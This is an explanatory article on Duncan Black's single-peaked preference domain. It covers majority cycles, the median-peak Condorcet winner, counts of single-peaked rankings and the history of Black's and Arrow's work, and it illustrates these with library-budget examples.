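# Black's single-peaked domain: preferences restricted to one fixed axis of alternatives

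## Majority voting, cycles and Black's condition

In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, Black's single-peaked domain is the set of all rankings that fall away on both sides of a favourite when the alternatives are arranged in one fixed order, such as left to right or cheap to expensive. It is named after the Scottish economist Duncan Black (1908–1991), who showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles when every voter's ranking has this shape. Without some such restriction, a group can prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a by majority, even if each person's preferences are consistent.

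### Head-to-head majorities

A ranking lists all the alternatives from best to worst, with no ties. For example, bac means b is best, then a, then c. The alternatives can be anything a group might choose between, such as candidates or tax rates. A profile lists the rankings of all N voters, with one entry per voter, so a ranking that two voters share appears twice.

Majority voting compares two alternatives by counting how many voters rank each above the other. The results of all these head-to-head contests form the majority relation. Most of the theory assumes that the number of voters, N, is odd, because then no contest can end in a tie.

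An alternative that wins all its contests is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician whose *Essai* of 1785 founded much of this subject. There can be at most one, since two of them would each have to beat the other. It need not be the alternative with the most first places. Rowley (2008), in *The Perspective of the History of Thought*, illustrates Condorcet's doubts about counting only first places with a group of 60 voters, of whom 23 hold acb, 19 hold bca, 16 hold cba and 2 hold cab. Alternative a has the most first places, with 23, but 35 of the 60 voters prefer b to a and 37 prefer c to a, so a would lose to either rival alone. The Condorcet winner is c, which also beats b by 41 to 19, although it has the fewest first places.

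### Condorcet's cycle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, gives the minimum case of three voters and three alternatives, in which one voter ranks them abc, another bca and the third cab. The table shows which alternative each voter supports in each contest.

| Contest | Voter with abc | Voter with bca | Voter with cab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
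| a against b | a | b | a | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b | b | c | b wins 2–1 |
| c against a | a | c | c | c wins 2–1 |

So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The majority relation is cyclic even though each voter's ranking is transitive. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, introduced the word "cycle" for this a century after Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* uses the same three rankings to introduce the problem.

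Because of this cycle, whoever sets the order of voting can pick the result without anyone changing their preferences. Suppose these three people form a committee that votes on two alternatives first and then puts the winner against the third. If a meets b first, a wins and then loses to c. If b meets c first, b wins and then loses to a. If c meets a first, c wins and then loses to b.

Cycles can also occur in groups that are neither tiny nor perfectly balanced. In another of Rowley's examples, 60 voters divide into 23 with abc, 17 with bca, 2 with bac, 10 with cab and 8 with cba. Here a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25, so changing one vote would not reverse any of these results.

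With three alternatives, each of three voters has six possible rankings, which makes 216 possible profiles. A cycle occurs only when the voters hold the three rankings of Condorcet's example, or the three reversed rankings. Each set of three can be distributed among the voters in six ways, so 12 profiles, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle. Black studied this smallest case on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely, and thought that the chance of a cycle would rise rapidly with more alternatives and more voters. Rowley reports that later analysis proved him right. The one-in-eighteen figure depends heavily on the assumption of equally likely rankings, though, and real voters do not form their opinions at random.

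A cycle can also occur among alternatives ranked below a Condorcet winner. If all three of Condorcet's voters rank a new alternative d first, d is a Condorcet winner, but a, b and c still form a cycle below it. The group can choose d, but majority voting does not give it a full ranking of the alternatives, which it may want in case its first choice turns out to be unavailable.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in work of 1950 and 1951 that other reasonable voting rules run into trouble too. With three or more alternatives and voters free to hold any ranking, no rule can always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences and settle each pair using only voters' rankings of that pair, unless it copies one voter's ranking.

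### Limiting which rankings can occur

One way to avoid majority cycles is to restrict the rankings that voters may hold. The set of allowed rankings is called a domain. A Condorcet domain is one in which the majority relation never has a cycle when the number of voters is odd, whichever of the allowed rankings each voter holds. Any domain that contains abc, bca and cab fails this condition, because three voters who each hold a different one of these rankings produce a cycle.

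Some Condorcet domains are easy to find but not very interesting. Any domain with only two rankings qualifies, because with an odd number of voters more than half must share a ranking, and the majority relation then matches it. Black found a less obvious restriction, which has some reason behind it and rules out cycles while still leaving voters real room to disagree.

Suppose a town council must set the yearly budget of its library, and proposals a, b, c and d are for one, two, three and four million pounds. A councillor who favours b will probably like a proposal less the further it is from two million. Such a ranking is single-peaked, meaning that on each side of the favourite, nearer alternatives rank higher. The condition does not restrict how the councillor compares a smaller budget with a larger one on the other side of b, so bacd, bcad and bcda are all single-peaked. If we place the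 proposals along a line in order of budget and plot each one's rank as a height, with the favourite highest, the curve rises to one peak and then falls.

Another councillor thinks a library is worth doing properly or not at all, and so ranks the options dabc. The curve starts fairly high at a, falls through b to its lowest point at c, and rises to its highest point at d. It has a peak at each end, so the ranking is not single-peaked.

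Whether a ranking is single-peaked depends on the order of the alternatives. The ranking dabc would be single-peaked, with its favourite at one end, if the proposals stood in the order d, a, b, c, and any single ranking can be made single-peaked in the same way. Black's condition is restrictive because every voter's ranking must be single-peaked on the same axis. Black's domain consists of all the rankings that are single-peaked on one given axis. It contains 2^(n-1) rankings for n alternatives, so with four budget levels it contains 8 of the 24 possible rankings.

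Condorcet's three voters cannot all have single-peaked preferences on the same axis, because whichever alternative is in the middle, one of them ranks it last. A single-peaked ranking of three alternatives never puts the middle one last, since a voter whose favourite is at one end must prefer the middle to the far end. Rowley's first group of 60 voters is single-peaked when c is placed between a and b, and c is its Condorcet winner. In the group of 60 with the cycle, every alternative comes last for at least one voter, so the group is not single-peaked on any axis.

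Black's condition is sufficient to prevent majority cycles, but not necessary. If three voters hold abc, one holds bca and one holds cab, no axis fits all five, but the majority relation is still the ranking abc.

The oldest case that scholars of voting discuss may well have been single-peaked. Around 105 CE, McLean recounts, the Roman Senate had to decide the fate of the freedmen of Afranius Dexter, who had been found dead. Senators were divided between acquittal, banishment and death. Pliny the Younger led those for acquittal, the largest faction but not a majority, and pressed for a three-way vote that he expected to win. The leader of those who wanted death then moved his followers to banishment, which won. If the senators judged the options by severity, which McLean thinks is a reasonable assumption, banishment was the middle option and the Condorcet winner, and the two sides' manoeuvres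 cancelled out.

In *Voters' Preference*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Farquharson (1966) suggested that British voters' preferences were single-peaked with the parties ordered from left to right, so that Conservatives would generally prefer the Liberals to Labour. He offered this as a reasonable assumption, not a finding.

### How Black arrived at the idea

Black took a first degree in mathematics and physics at Glasgow, but did not find the mathematics exciting and moved to economics. His close friend, the economist Ronald Coase, recalled that the decisive influence on him was A. K. White, a politics lecturer who discussed whether there could be a pure science of politics (foreword to Black and Newing, 1998, *The Theory of Committees and Elections*). The question interested Black for the rest of his life. He learned the analytical methods he later applied to it at the newly founded Dundee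 School of Economics, where the other teachers came from the London School of Economics.

Black had this insight in February 1942. By Rowley's account, he was on fire watch late one night in the green drawing room of Warwick Castle, in case of air raids, and was playing with diagrams that showed motions as points on a line and preferences as single-peaked curves. He saw, "in a shock of recognition", that the motion at the middle peak could defeat all the others.

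Black published the result in 1948, in the paper "On the Rationale of Group Decision-making". An online comment, *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, reproduces the set-up, in which a committee must decide by vote among motions on some topic. Black did not ask where the motions came from, and he treated choosing among candidates in an election as the same problem. He assumed that the committee had an odd number of members and that the motions could be ordered along the horizontal axis so that every member's preference curve was single-peaked.

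Black joined the points of each curve with straight lines, but only the points have meaning, since they represent the motions, and only their relative heights matter. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, quotes Black's aim as finding "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority". Such a motion is a Condorcet winner, and Black proved that the motion at the median peak is one. He first assumed that members vote according to their real preferences, then concluded that no member or group of members could get a motion they liked better adopted by voting differently, because everyone who prefers another motion to the winner already votes for it in a vote between the two, and it still loses.

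Black made a limited claim for the condition, expecting it to hold in "some important practical problems". The natural cases are numerical quantities, such as the legal age for leaving school. Vlek also lists motions with their amendments, and leaves open whether candidates fit. The doubt is fair because candidates, unlike ages, have an agreed order only to the extent that voters see them in the same way.

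In the paper, Black also considered committees whose members' preference curves are not single-peaked. He found that a motion that beats all the others may not exist in such committees, and added that this was "by no means exceptional". He had rediscovered Condorcet's cycle, though people often credit Arrow with the rediscovery, wrongly in Rowley's view.

Black's book *The Theory of Committees and Elections* followed in 1958 and combined the theory with a history of his forgotten predecessors. In the preface, as it appears in the reissue (Black 1987), he traced the theory to his reading of English political philosophers and Italian writers on public finance, and thanked Coase for early help with its general outline. While researching the history, Black visited the library of Dodgson's Oxford college to see whether Dodgson had read the French work on voting, and found the pages of the crucial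 volume uncut. McLean cites this as one reason to regard Dodgson's discoveries as entirely his own.

Arrow independently worked out the equivalent of Black's theorem on single-peaked preferences at the Cowles Commission, an economics research group in Chicago, and learned a month later that Black had already published it. This account comes from a University of Lausanne abstract for a talk by Herrade Igersheim, a research director at the French research agency CNRS. Arrow's impossibility theorem followed in the summer of 1948. Black and the mathematician R. A. Newing sent a further paper to the journal *Econometrica* in November 1949, and heard about eighteen months later that they could publish it if they related their work to Arrow's new book. They withdrew the paper and published it as a booklet. Igersheim (2025), in *Duncan Black and group decision-making*, reconstructs the quarrel between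 Black and Arrow from archives in Glasgow, Stanford and Chicago, and describes how Arrow's book overshadowed Black's work.

That book, *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), nonetheless gave Black's condition a prominent place. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, point out that Arrow spent two chapters after his theorem on what happens when the rankings voters can hold are restricted. He put single-peaked preferences under the heading of similarity, next to the much stronger idea, which he associated with Rousseau and Kant, that everyone shares the same preferences. Black's voters need to agree only that the alternatives lie along the same line, and can disagree about which point on it is best.

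## Which rankings a fixed axis allows

An axis is written with commas, as in a, b, c, d, and a ranking without them, as in abcd. A voter's ranking with favourite p is single-peaked on the axis if, for any alternatives x and y, the voter ranks y above x whenever y lies between p and x. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) take this definition from Black in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*. If p is at one end of the axis, the ranking must follow the axis to the other end.

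### Three equivalent conditions

For a given axis, these three conditions pick out exactly the same rankings:

- The ranking falls away on both sides of the favourite.
- For every number t from 1 to n, the top t alternatives form an unbroken stretch of the axis.
- Of any three alternatives, the one that stands in the middle on the axis never comes last.

The library councillor who ranks the budgets dabc, from best to worst, violates all of these conditions on the axis a, b, c, d. The councillor ranks a above c, even though c lies between a and the favourite, d. The top two, d and a, are at opposite ends of the axis, with b and c between them. Among a, b and d, the councillor ranks the middle one, b, last.

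To see why the conditions are equivalent, start with a ranking that falls away on both sides of its favourite p. If alternatives x, y and z stand in that order on the axis, y cannot rank last of the three. If y is the favourite, it ranks above both x and z. If p is to the left of y, then y lies between p and z and so ranks above z, and if p is to the right of y, then y lies between p and x and so ranks above x.

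Now suppose that, among any three alternatives, the one in the middle on the axis never ranks last. Then the top t alternatives leave no gap on the axis. If they did, some alternative y outside the group would lie between two members of it. Both members would rank above y, so y would be the middle one of the three and rank last, which contradicts the assumption.

Conversely, a ranking is single-peaked if its top k alternatives form an unbroken stretch of the axis for every k. Suppose y lies between the favourite p and another alternative x on the axis. The alternatives ranked at or above x form an unbroken stretch containing both p and x, so they include y. Since y is not x, it ranks above x.

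Elkind and colleagues give essentially this proof. They note that Arrow worked with the condition on three alternatives, which makes violations easy to spot. They also show that it is enough to check each set of three neighbours on the axis. Suppose y lies between x and z on the axis but ranks below both, and another alternative, w, lies between x and y. If w ranks above y, then w, y and z form a narrower set of three with the middle one ranked last. If w ranks below y, then x, w and y form such a set. Repeating this step always leads to three neighbours. With ten alternatives, this takes 8 checks instead of 120.

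### Building a ranking from the bottom up

We can also use the condition on unbroken stretches to list all the single-peaked rankings. Each voter's top n − 1 alternatives must form an unbroken stretch, so the voter must rank one of the two ends of the axis last. The next-to-last alternative must then be an end of what remains, and so on until only the favourite is left.

On the axis a, b, c, d, for example, a voter might put d last. That leaves a, b, c, from which the voter might take a as the next worst, and then c from the remaining pair. The result is bcad. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, count the domain in this way. Each of the n − 1 steps offers two choices, and different choices lead to different rankings, so there are 2^(n-1) of them. For four alternatives, the eight rankings are:

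| Favourite | Single-peaked rankings on a, b, c, d | Number |
|---|---|---|
| a | abcd | 1 |
| b | bacd, bcad, bcda | 3 |
| c | cbad, cbda, cdba | 3 |
| d | dcba | 1 |

The numbers in the last column are binomial coefficients. A favourite at position j on the axis has j − 1 alternatives to its left and n − j to its right. The axis fixes the order within each side, so the voter can choose only how to merge the two sides into one list. There are C(n-1, j-1) ways to choose which j − 1 of the n − 1 places below the top go to the left-hand alternatives.

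In *Condorcet Domains*, Puppe and Slinko (2025) describe Zhan's code, which records these choices as a string of signs. From the top of the ranking down, each alternative after the first gets a minus if it lies to the left of all those ranked above it and a plus if it lies to their right. On the axis 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the ranking 34251 becomes + − + −. The two minus signs correspond to 2 and 1, the alternatives to the left of the favourite, 3. Each string of n − 1 signs belongs to exactly one ranking, which again gives 2^(n-1) rankings.

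With seven alternatives, the numbers of possible rankings for each favourite, in order along the axis, are 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1. A voter whose favourite is in the middle can hold any of 20 rankings, while a voter whose favourite is at an end can hold only one. These numbers count possible rankings, not voters, so most members of a real committee might still favour one end.

An alternative's position on the axis also limits how low a voter can rank it. Each voter ranks any alternative other than the favourite above everything further out on the same side of the favourite. The middle one of seven alternatives has three on each side, so no voter can rank it lower than fourth. Only the two alternatives at the ends can take every rank from first to last.

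As the number of alternatives grows, the single-peaked rankings soon become a tiny share of all rankings:

| n | All rankings (n!) | Black's domain (2^(n-1)) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 1 in 3 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | about 1 in 79 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | about 1 in 7,088 |

Going from nine alternatives to ten doubles the size of Black's domain but multiplies the number of all rankings by ten. These numbers are the same for every axis with n alternatives because there is only one such domain for each n, apart from the names of the alternatives, as Markström, Riis and Zhou (2024) point out in *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality and the Borda count*.

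### An order without distances

The three rankings with b on top differ only in where they place a, because the axis gives the order of the budgets but not the distances between them. A councillor who minds overspending more than underspending may rank a above c, while one who minds underspending more may rank c, and perhaps d, above a.

A stricter model uses distances. It places every alternative and voter at a point on a line and assumes that voters always prefer the nearer of two alternatives. All the rankings it produces are single-peaked, since the alternatives within any distance of a voter form an unbroken stretch. But many single-peaked rankings cannot arise this way.

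Suppose the councillors compare budgets a, b, c and d, of one, two, three and four million pounds, only by their distance from an ideal amount. A councillor with the ranking bcda prefers b to c, so their ideal must be below 2.5 million, but also prefers d to a, so it must be above 2.5 million. This contradiction rules out bcda, and the same argument in reverse rules out cbad. The other six single-peaked rankings can all occur. Moving d down to 3.5 million makes bcda possible, for example for a councillor with an ideal of 2.4 million. But no spacing of the four budgets allows both bcda and cbad, because bcda requires the midpoint between a and d to be below the midpoint between b and c, while cbad requires it to be above.

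As a voter's ideal point slides along the line from left to right, the ranking changes only when the point passes the midpoint between two alternatives, where the voter switches from preferring the left one to preferring the right one. With n alternatives there are n(n-1)/2 pairs, so the voter goes through at most n(n-1)/2 + 1 rankings. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2026) lists this maximum as the size of the domain when alternatives are placed at random on an interval. For four, seven and ten alternatives, it is 7, 22 and 46 rankings, compared with 8, 64 and 512 in Black's domain.

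So the distance model is much more restrictive than Black's, because it requires voters to agree on the spacing of the alternatives as well as their order. If each voter could have their own spacing, distances would produce every ranking in Black's domain.

### Why the axis must be common to all voters

If each voter could have a separate axis, single-peakedness would exclude no rankings. To build an axis for a given ranking, we place its top alternative first, then add the others from best to worst, each at the left or right end of the line so far. The ranking is single-peaked on every axis built this way. Each of the n − 1 additions can go left or right, which gives 2^(n-1) lines. A line and its reverse count as the same axis, so every ranking is single-peaked on 2^(n-2) axes.

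Lackner and Lackner list four axes that the ranking abcd fits: a, b, c, d; b, a, c, d; c, a, b, d; and c, b, a, d. Four alternatives have 12 axes, so each ranking fits a third of them.

Condorcet's three voters, with the rankings abc, bca and cab, show that majority preferences can cycle when voters' rankings don't all fit the same axis. With three alternatives, the middle one determines the axis, so there are three axes. A ranking fits an axis unless it puts the middle alternative last.

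| Ranking | a in the middle | b in the middle | c in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | fits | fits | does not fit |
| bca | does not fit | fits | fits |
| cab | fits | does not fit | fits |

Each voter fits two of the three axes, and any two voters share one, but no axis fits all three voters. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) uses the same argument to show that no axis fits a profile in which three voters each rank a different one of three alternatives last.

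With four alternatives, two voters can be enough to rule out every axis. Suppose one councillor ranks the budgets dabc and another dcba. The first puts c last and the second puts a last, so c and a must be the ends of any common axis, with b and d between them. The first councillor ranks b below both a and d, so b cannot lie between them and must be next to c. The second ranks b below both c and d, so b must be next to a. It cannot be next to both, because d also lies between a and c. Therefore neither the axis by size of budget nor any other makes both rankings single-peaked.

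Every profile that fits no axis contains at least one of these two kinds of conflict, according to a theorem by the economists Ballester and Haeringer that Lackner and Lackner restate. In one, three voters each put a different one of three alternatives last. In the other, two voters rank three alternatives in opposite orders, and both prefer some fourth alternative to the middle one of those three. In the example, the councillors rank a, b and c in opposite orders, and both prefer d to b.

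Voters may roughly agree on an axis and still have this problem. Elkind and colleagues mention that it can be hard to say whether a party focused on the environment is further left than one focused on women's rights. Call these parties e and w, and add a centre party c and a right-wing party r. The rankings rcwe and ewcr are single-peaked on the axis e, w, c, r, and the ranking rcew is single-peaked on w, e, c, r. The two axes differ only in the order of e and w, but the three voters each rank a different party last, so they have no common axis.

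Other pairs of voters leave only one possible axis. If one voter holds abcd and another holds dcba, then a and d must be the ends, with b next to a and c next to d, so only the axis a, b, c, d fits both. Puppe (2016) observes in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited* that a single-peaked domain can contain only one pair of completely reversed rankings. In Black's domain, this pair is the axis read from each end. Liversidge (2020) notes in *Counting Condorcet Domains* that these two rankings determine the whole domain. Black's domain is therefore a different set of rankings for each of the n!/2 possible axes.

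### An axis fixed beforehand or found afterwards

"Single-peaked" has two meanings in the literature. It can mean that the voters' rankings fit an axis fixed before anyone votes, such as the order of budgets by size in the library example. It can also mean that some axis fits all the rankings, even if a researcher finds it only after looking at them. Grofman uses this looser sense in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*.

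Barberà and colleagues distinguish an axis fixed beforehand from one that may depend on the profile by what each excludes. A fixed axis excludes particular rankings and leaves every voter the same 2^(n-1) to choose from, whatever the other voters' rankings are. If the axis may depend on the profile, no ranking is excluded by itself, but once some voters hold certain rankings, others are no longer available to the rest. Only a fixed axis therefore gives a domain in the sense of a list of rankings open to each voter separately, as Black's does.

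In the smallest case, three voters can form 216 profiles over three alternatives. If the axis is fixed beforehand, each voter has four rankings to choose from, so 64 of these profiles are single-peaked. If any axis is allowed, Lackner and Lackner's formula gives 168. In the other 48, each alternative comes last for one voter. Only 12 of these 48 produce a majority cycle, so even the looser version rules out 36 profiles that have no cycle.

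For N voters and three alternatives, the formula gives 3 × (4^N − 2^N) profiles. Each of the three axes allows 4^N profiles, but a profile in which every voter ranks the same alternative last fits two axes, so the subtraction corrects for counting it twice. Choosing the axis after seeing the voters' rankings therefore at most triples the number of profiles allowed. With 11 voters, about 1.2 per cent of all profiles fit a given axis, and about 3.5 per cent fit at least one.

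With more alternatives there are more axes to choose from, but also more ways for voters to conflict. If two voters each draw a ranking of four alternatives at random, the chance that some axis fits both is 20 in 24. With ten alternatives it falls to about 1.3 per cent. Real voters do not rank at random, but the figures show that even two voters may share no axis when the list of alternatives is long.

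The difference also matters when voters might misreport their preferences. If the axis depends on the profile, a false ranking can change which axis fits, or make the profile fit no axis at all. Barberà and colleagues cite Penn, Patty and Gailmard, who pointed out that protection against manipulation by groups of voters is unattainable when profiles may have different axes. Barberà and colleagues also note that a single axis for all profiles is a much stronger form of the similarity between voters that Arrow had in mind.

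### Deleting alternatives

Suppose the council drops proposal c, and each councillor keeps the remaining three in the same order. The eight rankings on a, b, c, d then shrink to four: abd, bad, bda and dba. These are exactly the rankings that are single-peaked on the shorter axis a, b, d. Three of the original rankings become bad, two become bda, two become dba, and one becomes abd.

On any axis, deleting an alternative leaves a single-peaked ranking single-peaked. Any three remaining alternatives keep their order on the axis, and each voter still ranks them the same way, so the middle one still does not come last among the three.

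Puppe and Slinko also prove that every single-peaked ranking of the remaining alternatives can be obtained by deleting the alternative from a longer single-peaked ranking. We can construct the longer ranking by putting the deleted alternative back directly below whichever of its neighbours on the original axis ranks higher. The result is single-peaked on the original axis. For example, if deleting c leaves dba, the neighbours of c are b and d. Since d ranks higher, c goes directly below it, which gives dcba.

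Deleting alternatives one at a time extends this result to any number of deletions. The rankings that voters can hold over any k remaining alternatives form the complete Black's domain on those k, which contains 2^(k-1) rankings. For example, if a committee strikes out seven of ten budgets, its members can still hold any of the four single-peaked rankings of the remaining three.

Unlike single-peakedness, the existence of a Condorcet winner can be lost when an alternative is removed. If Condorcet's three voters all rank d above the three alternatives in their cycle, d is the Condorcet winner, but removing d leaves none. No axis fits these voters' rankings even with d included, because it would still fit after d was removed, and no axis fits the cycle.

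## Why majority voting always has a winner on one axis

When an odd number N of voters have single-peaked rankings on the same axis, the Condorcet winner is the median of their favourites. To find it, we list the voters' favourites, or peaks, in order along the axis, including an alternative once for each voter who ranks it first, and take the middle entry, which is number (N + 1)/2.

### The median peak beats every rival

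Suppose seven councillors must choose between the library budgets a, b, c and d, and their peaks in order are a, a, b, b, c, d, d. The median peak is the fourth, b. Against a, budget b gets the votes of the five councillors whose peaks are at b or further right. Against c, it gets the votes of the four whose peaks are at a or b. The same four prefer b to d, so b wins again, whichever way the councillor with peak c votes.

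The general proof works the same way. Let m be the median peak and x any alternative to its left. Every voter whose peak is at m or further right prefers m to x, because m either is that voter's favourite or lies between it and x. These voters include the median voter and everyone later in the list, so there are at least (N + 1)/2 of them, more than half. If x is to the right of m, the median voter and everyone earlier in the list prefer m.

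The proof doesn't rely on how voters rank alternatives on opposite sides of their peaks, which are the only rankings that the axis and the peaks don't determine. The peaks alone therefore determine the winner. A committee would need 45 votes to compare every pair of ten budgets, but it can find the median from a single ballot on which each member writes a favourite. Vlek considers finding the winner quickly to be one of Black's main aims. The winner also doesn't depend on how extreme the outer peaks are, so b would still win if the two councillors who favour d wanted forty million pounds instead of four.

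The order of voting does not affect the winner either, as long as members vote according to their real preferences. The median peak wins its first contest and every later one. Without a Condorcet winner, a series of votes can end badly, as an example from Puppe and Slinko shows. Three voters rank the alternatives abcd, bcda and cdab, from best to worst, and no common axis fits all three rankings. Suppose b first faces c, the winner faces a, and the winner of that vote faces d. Then b beats c, a beats b, and d beats a, so the group chooses d even though all three voters prefer c to d.

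### From one winner to a full ranking

A Condorcet winner can exist even when other alternatives form a cycle, as in the example where Condorcet's three voters all ranked d first. Single-peaked preferences on one axis rule out these cycles too. Suppose some of the alternatives formed a cycle, and we deleted all the others. The remaining alternatives would keep their order in each voter's ranking, so the majority results between them would stay the same. Deletion also keeps the rankings single-peaked, so by the median argument, one of the remaining alternatives must beat all the others. But every alternative in a cycle loses to another member, so the cycle cannot exist.

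With an odd number of voters there are no ties, and a majority relation without ties or cycles is a ranking. If x beats y and y beats z, then x must beat z, because otherwise the three would form a cycle. We can build the ranking by repeatedly finding the Condorcet winner and removing it from the list. If the council's first choice is unavailable, its second choice is the alternative that beats everything else still on the list.

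Elkind and colleagues also give a proof showing that a cycle would require a voter whose ranking is not single-peaked. Without ties, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so the proof only needs to rule out cycles of three. Suppose three alternatives form a cycle. Let y be the one in the middle on the axis, x the one that beats y, and z the one that beats x. More than half of the voters prefer z to x and more than half prefer x to y, so at least one voter has both preferences. That voter ranks z first, x second and y last, but no single-peaked ranking puts the middle alternative last of the three. The argument works whenever every set of three alternatives includes one that no voter ranks last among them, which is a special case of a condition that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1966.

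The overlap between majorities also shows that the majority ranking is itself single-peaked. Suppose it put y last among x, y and z, where y is the middle alternative on the axis. Then more than half of the voters would prefer x to y, and more than half would prefer z to y. At least one voter would belong to both majorities and rank y last, which is again impossible. Puppe and Slinko (2024), in *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report*, state the general result that if an odd number of voters have rankings from a maximal Condorcet domain, their majority ranking also belongs to that domain. A Condorcet domain is maximal if no ranking can be added to it without making cycles possible. So if several town committees each send their majority ranking of the same budgets to a county board, and the board counts those rankings as votes, the votes are also single-peaked. With an odd number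 of towns, the board's majority vote cannot produce a cycle.

Lecture notes by Starr and Kravitz (2009), in *Salvaging Majority Rule*, prove the result directly, by assuming that a beats b and b beats c and then going through the possible positions of the three on the axis:

- With b in the middle, every voter who prefers a to b must rank c last, and so prefers a to c.
- With a in the middle, every voter who prefers b to c must rank c last, and so prefers a to c.
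- With c in the middle, every voter who prefers b to c must rank a last, and so prefers b to a. Then b would beat a, which contradicts the assumption.

In both cases a beats c. The proof also shows that a gets at least as many votes against c as the winner got in the closer of the other two contests.

Starr and Kravitz present this as a way out of Arrow's theorem. With an odd number of single-peaked voters, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that voters be allowed to hold any ranking.

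### Five voters and five budgets

Suppose there are now five proposed budgets for the library, from one to five million pounds, labelled 1 to 5. Five councillors hold the rankings 12345, 21345, 32451, 43215 and 54321. All five rankings are single-peaked, with different peaks, so the median peak is 3. The table gives the number of councillors who prefer the row's budget to the column's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Contests won |
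|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **2** | 4 | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | – | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **4** | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | 4 | 2 |
| **5** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |

Budget 3 beats all the others, 2 beats everything except 3, 4 beats 1 and 5, and 1 beats 5. The majority ranking is therefore 32415. It is single-peaked because its top two budgets (2 and 3), top three (2 to 4) and top four (1 to 4) each form an unbroken stretch of the axis.

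We can get the same ranking from medians alone. After we delete 3, the councillors' favourites among the rest are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, with median 2. After we also delete 2, the favourites are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, with median 4. When only 1 and 5 are left, three of the five councillors prefer 1, so 1 comes fourth.

None of the five councillors holds the ranking 32415. The councillor with the median peak comes closest, with 32451, but a majority prefers 1 to 5. This can happen because the median voter may change after each deletion. The original median voter gets their first choice, but not necessarily the rest of their ranking. Elkind and colleagues give a similar example with three voters and four alternatives.

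The peaks alone do not determine the majority ranking below the winner. If the councillor with 43215 held 43251 instead, all five peaks would stay the same, but 5 would beat 1 by three votes to two, and the majority ranking would become 32451. A committee that wants a full ranking of its options therefore has to ask its members for more than their favourites.

### Even numbers and ties

With an even number of voters, the list of peaks has two middle entries. If both are the same alternative, that alternative still beats every rival, because more than half of the peaks are at or to the right of it and more than half are at or to the left of it. If the two entries differ, several alternatives may tie for the top.

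Elkind and colleagues give an example with six voters. On the axis of five budgets, their peaks are 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, so the two middle peaks are 2 and 4. Neither can lose a contest, and neither can 3, which lies between them but is nobody's favourite. The three voters with peaks at 4 and 5 prefer 3 to any smaller budget, and the three with peaks at 1 and 2 prefer it to any larger one. Three votes out of six are enough to avoid defeat. With an even number of voters, the unbeaten alternatives are always the two middle peaks and everything between them.

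Ties can prevent the majority results from forming a ranking, even one that allows ties. For example, suppose there are two voters with the rankings abc and bca, which are both single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. Both voters prefer b to c, so b beats c. They disagree about whether a is better than b, and about whether a is better than c, so a ties with b and with c. In a ranking that allows ties, b and c would then have to tie with each other, but b beats c.

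Even so, there can be no cycle in which each alternative strictly beats the next. Puppe and Slinko prove this by adding a voter. With an even number of voters, every victory is by at least two votes, so one more voter with any ranking from the domain cannot reverse it. Any cycle would therefore remain with an odd number of voters, which is impossible by the earlier proofs.

How a committee breaks ties still matters. Suppose our two voters toss a coin whenever a vote is tied, and vote first between a and b, then between the winner and c. If a wins the first toss and c wins the second, they choose c, although both prefer b to c.

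In Vlek's account, Black leaves the choice between the two middle peaks to the chair. A casting vote solves the problem as long as the chair uses it in line with one single-peaked ranking on the same axis. It then acts as one extra ballot, since a single vote changes only contests that would otherwise tie. The total number of votes becomes odd, so the whole guarantee holds again. Such a chair could not produce the coin's result, because that would require ranking c above a and a above b, which puts the middle alternative, b, last.

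With the six councillors above, a chair whose peak is 1 brings the list to 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, and the winner is 2. If the chair's peak is 5, the winner is 4. An outside chair whose peak is 3 could make 3 the winner. The casting vote can change the result by up to two million pounds, but no chair can move it outside the range from 2 to 4.

### What the winner need not be

The Condorcet winner had the fewest first places in Rowley's first group of 60, and it can have as few as one. If 50 of 101 voters have their peak at a, one at b and 50 at c, then b beats each of the others by 51 votes to 50. With an odd number of voters, the winner is the median peak, so it must be at least one voter's favourite.

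Plurality voting, in which each voter names one alternative and the one with the most votes wins, can fail to elect the Condorcet winner. A primer from the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago gives an example with three candidates, Red, Purple and Blue. Head to head, Purple beats Red with 55 per cent of the vote and Blue with 70 per cent. The voters are single-peaked with Purple in the middle, so Red is the first choice of 45 per cent, Blue of 30 per cent and Purple of 25 per cent. Plurality voting elects Red, even though most voters prefer Purple to Red. A run-off between the top two would not elect Purple either, because Purple comes third and is eliminated. Pliny was counting on the same effect when he pressed the Roman Senate for a three-way vote.

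The theorem guarantees that a majority-preferred alternative exists, but whether a committee or an electorate chooses it depends on the voting rule. The guarantee depends on the alternatives lying on a single line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out that it does not carry over to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension.

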